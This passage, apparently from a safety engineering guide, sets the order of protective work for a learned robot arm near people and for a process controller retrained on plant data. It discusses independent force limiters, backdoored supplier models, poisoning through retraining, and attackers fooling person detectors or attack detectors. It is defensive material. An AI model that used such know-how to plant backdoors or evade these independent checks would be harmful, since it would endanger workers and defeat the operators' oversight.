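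### Order of work for a robot arm near people

The main hazard is that the arm hits or crushes someone, so the first job is to install a separate controller that limits the arm's speed and force without using the learned model or its camera images. This controller limits the harm from a misplaced patch, a targeted attack or a backdoor. If it allows faster movement when nobody is near, it needs a reliable way to detect people, such as a light barrier, and an attacker may try to fool that too. A permanently low limit is safer but makes the robot slower.

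The engineers should then define a safe stop for each task. A motionless arm is usually harmless, but not if it is pressing someone against a table or holding a pan of hot oil. Tests should include targeted attacks that start the arm unexpectedly or prevent it from letting go, and should record speed and contact force as well as unfinished tasks.

Backdoors come next, especially if the company bought the model. Testers can't try every trigger, so the supplier's control over its training process matters more than another round of ordinary tests. Untargeted patches that only make the arm drop packages can come last if the packages are harmless and the force limits work. They may still cost the company a lot of money.

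### Order of work for a process controller retrained on plant data

Poisoning should come first in this case, because each retraining gives an attacker another chance to change the controller. The most important protection is an emergency shutdown system that has its own sensors and fixed limits and that engineers never retrain on the plant's data. The second is protected storage for records of every output that has a safety limit.

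Before a new controller takes over, engineers should carry out the independent experiment and the staged commissioning described in the fifth section. Both help against untargeted changes to the data and against many targeted ones.

If the operator also retrains the attack detector, the detector needs its own protection. Running an older, fixed version alongside the new one would help show whether poisoned data have caused the new version to accept false signals. The older version will give more false alarms as the plant ages, so someone has to investigate why the two versions disagree before replacing the older one.

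Falsified live readings come next. If the plant is unstable on its own, the sensors that reveal the unstable motion need protection first.
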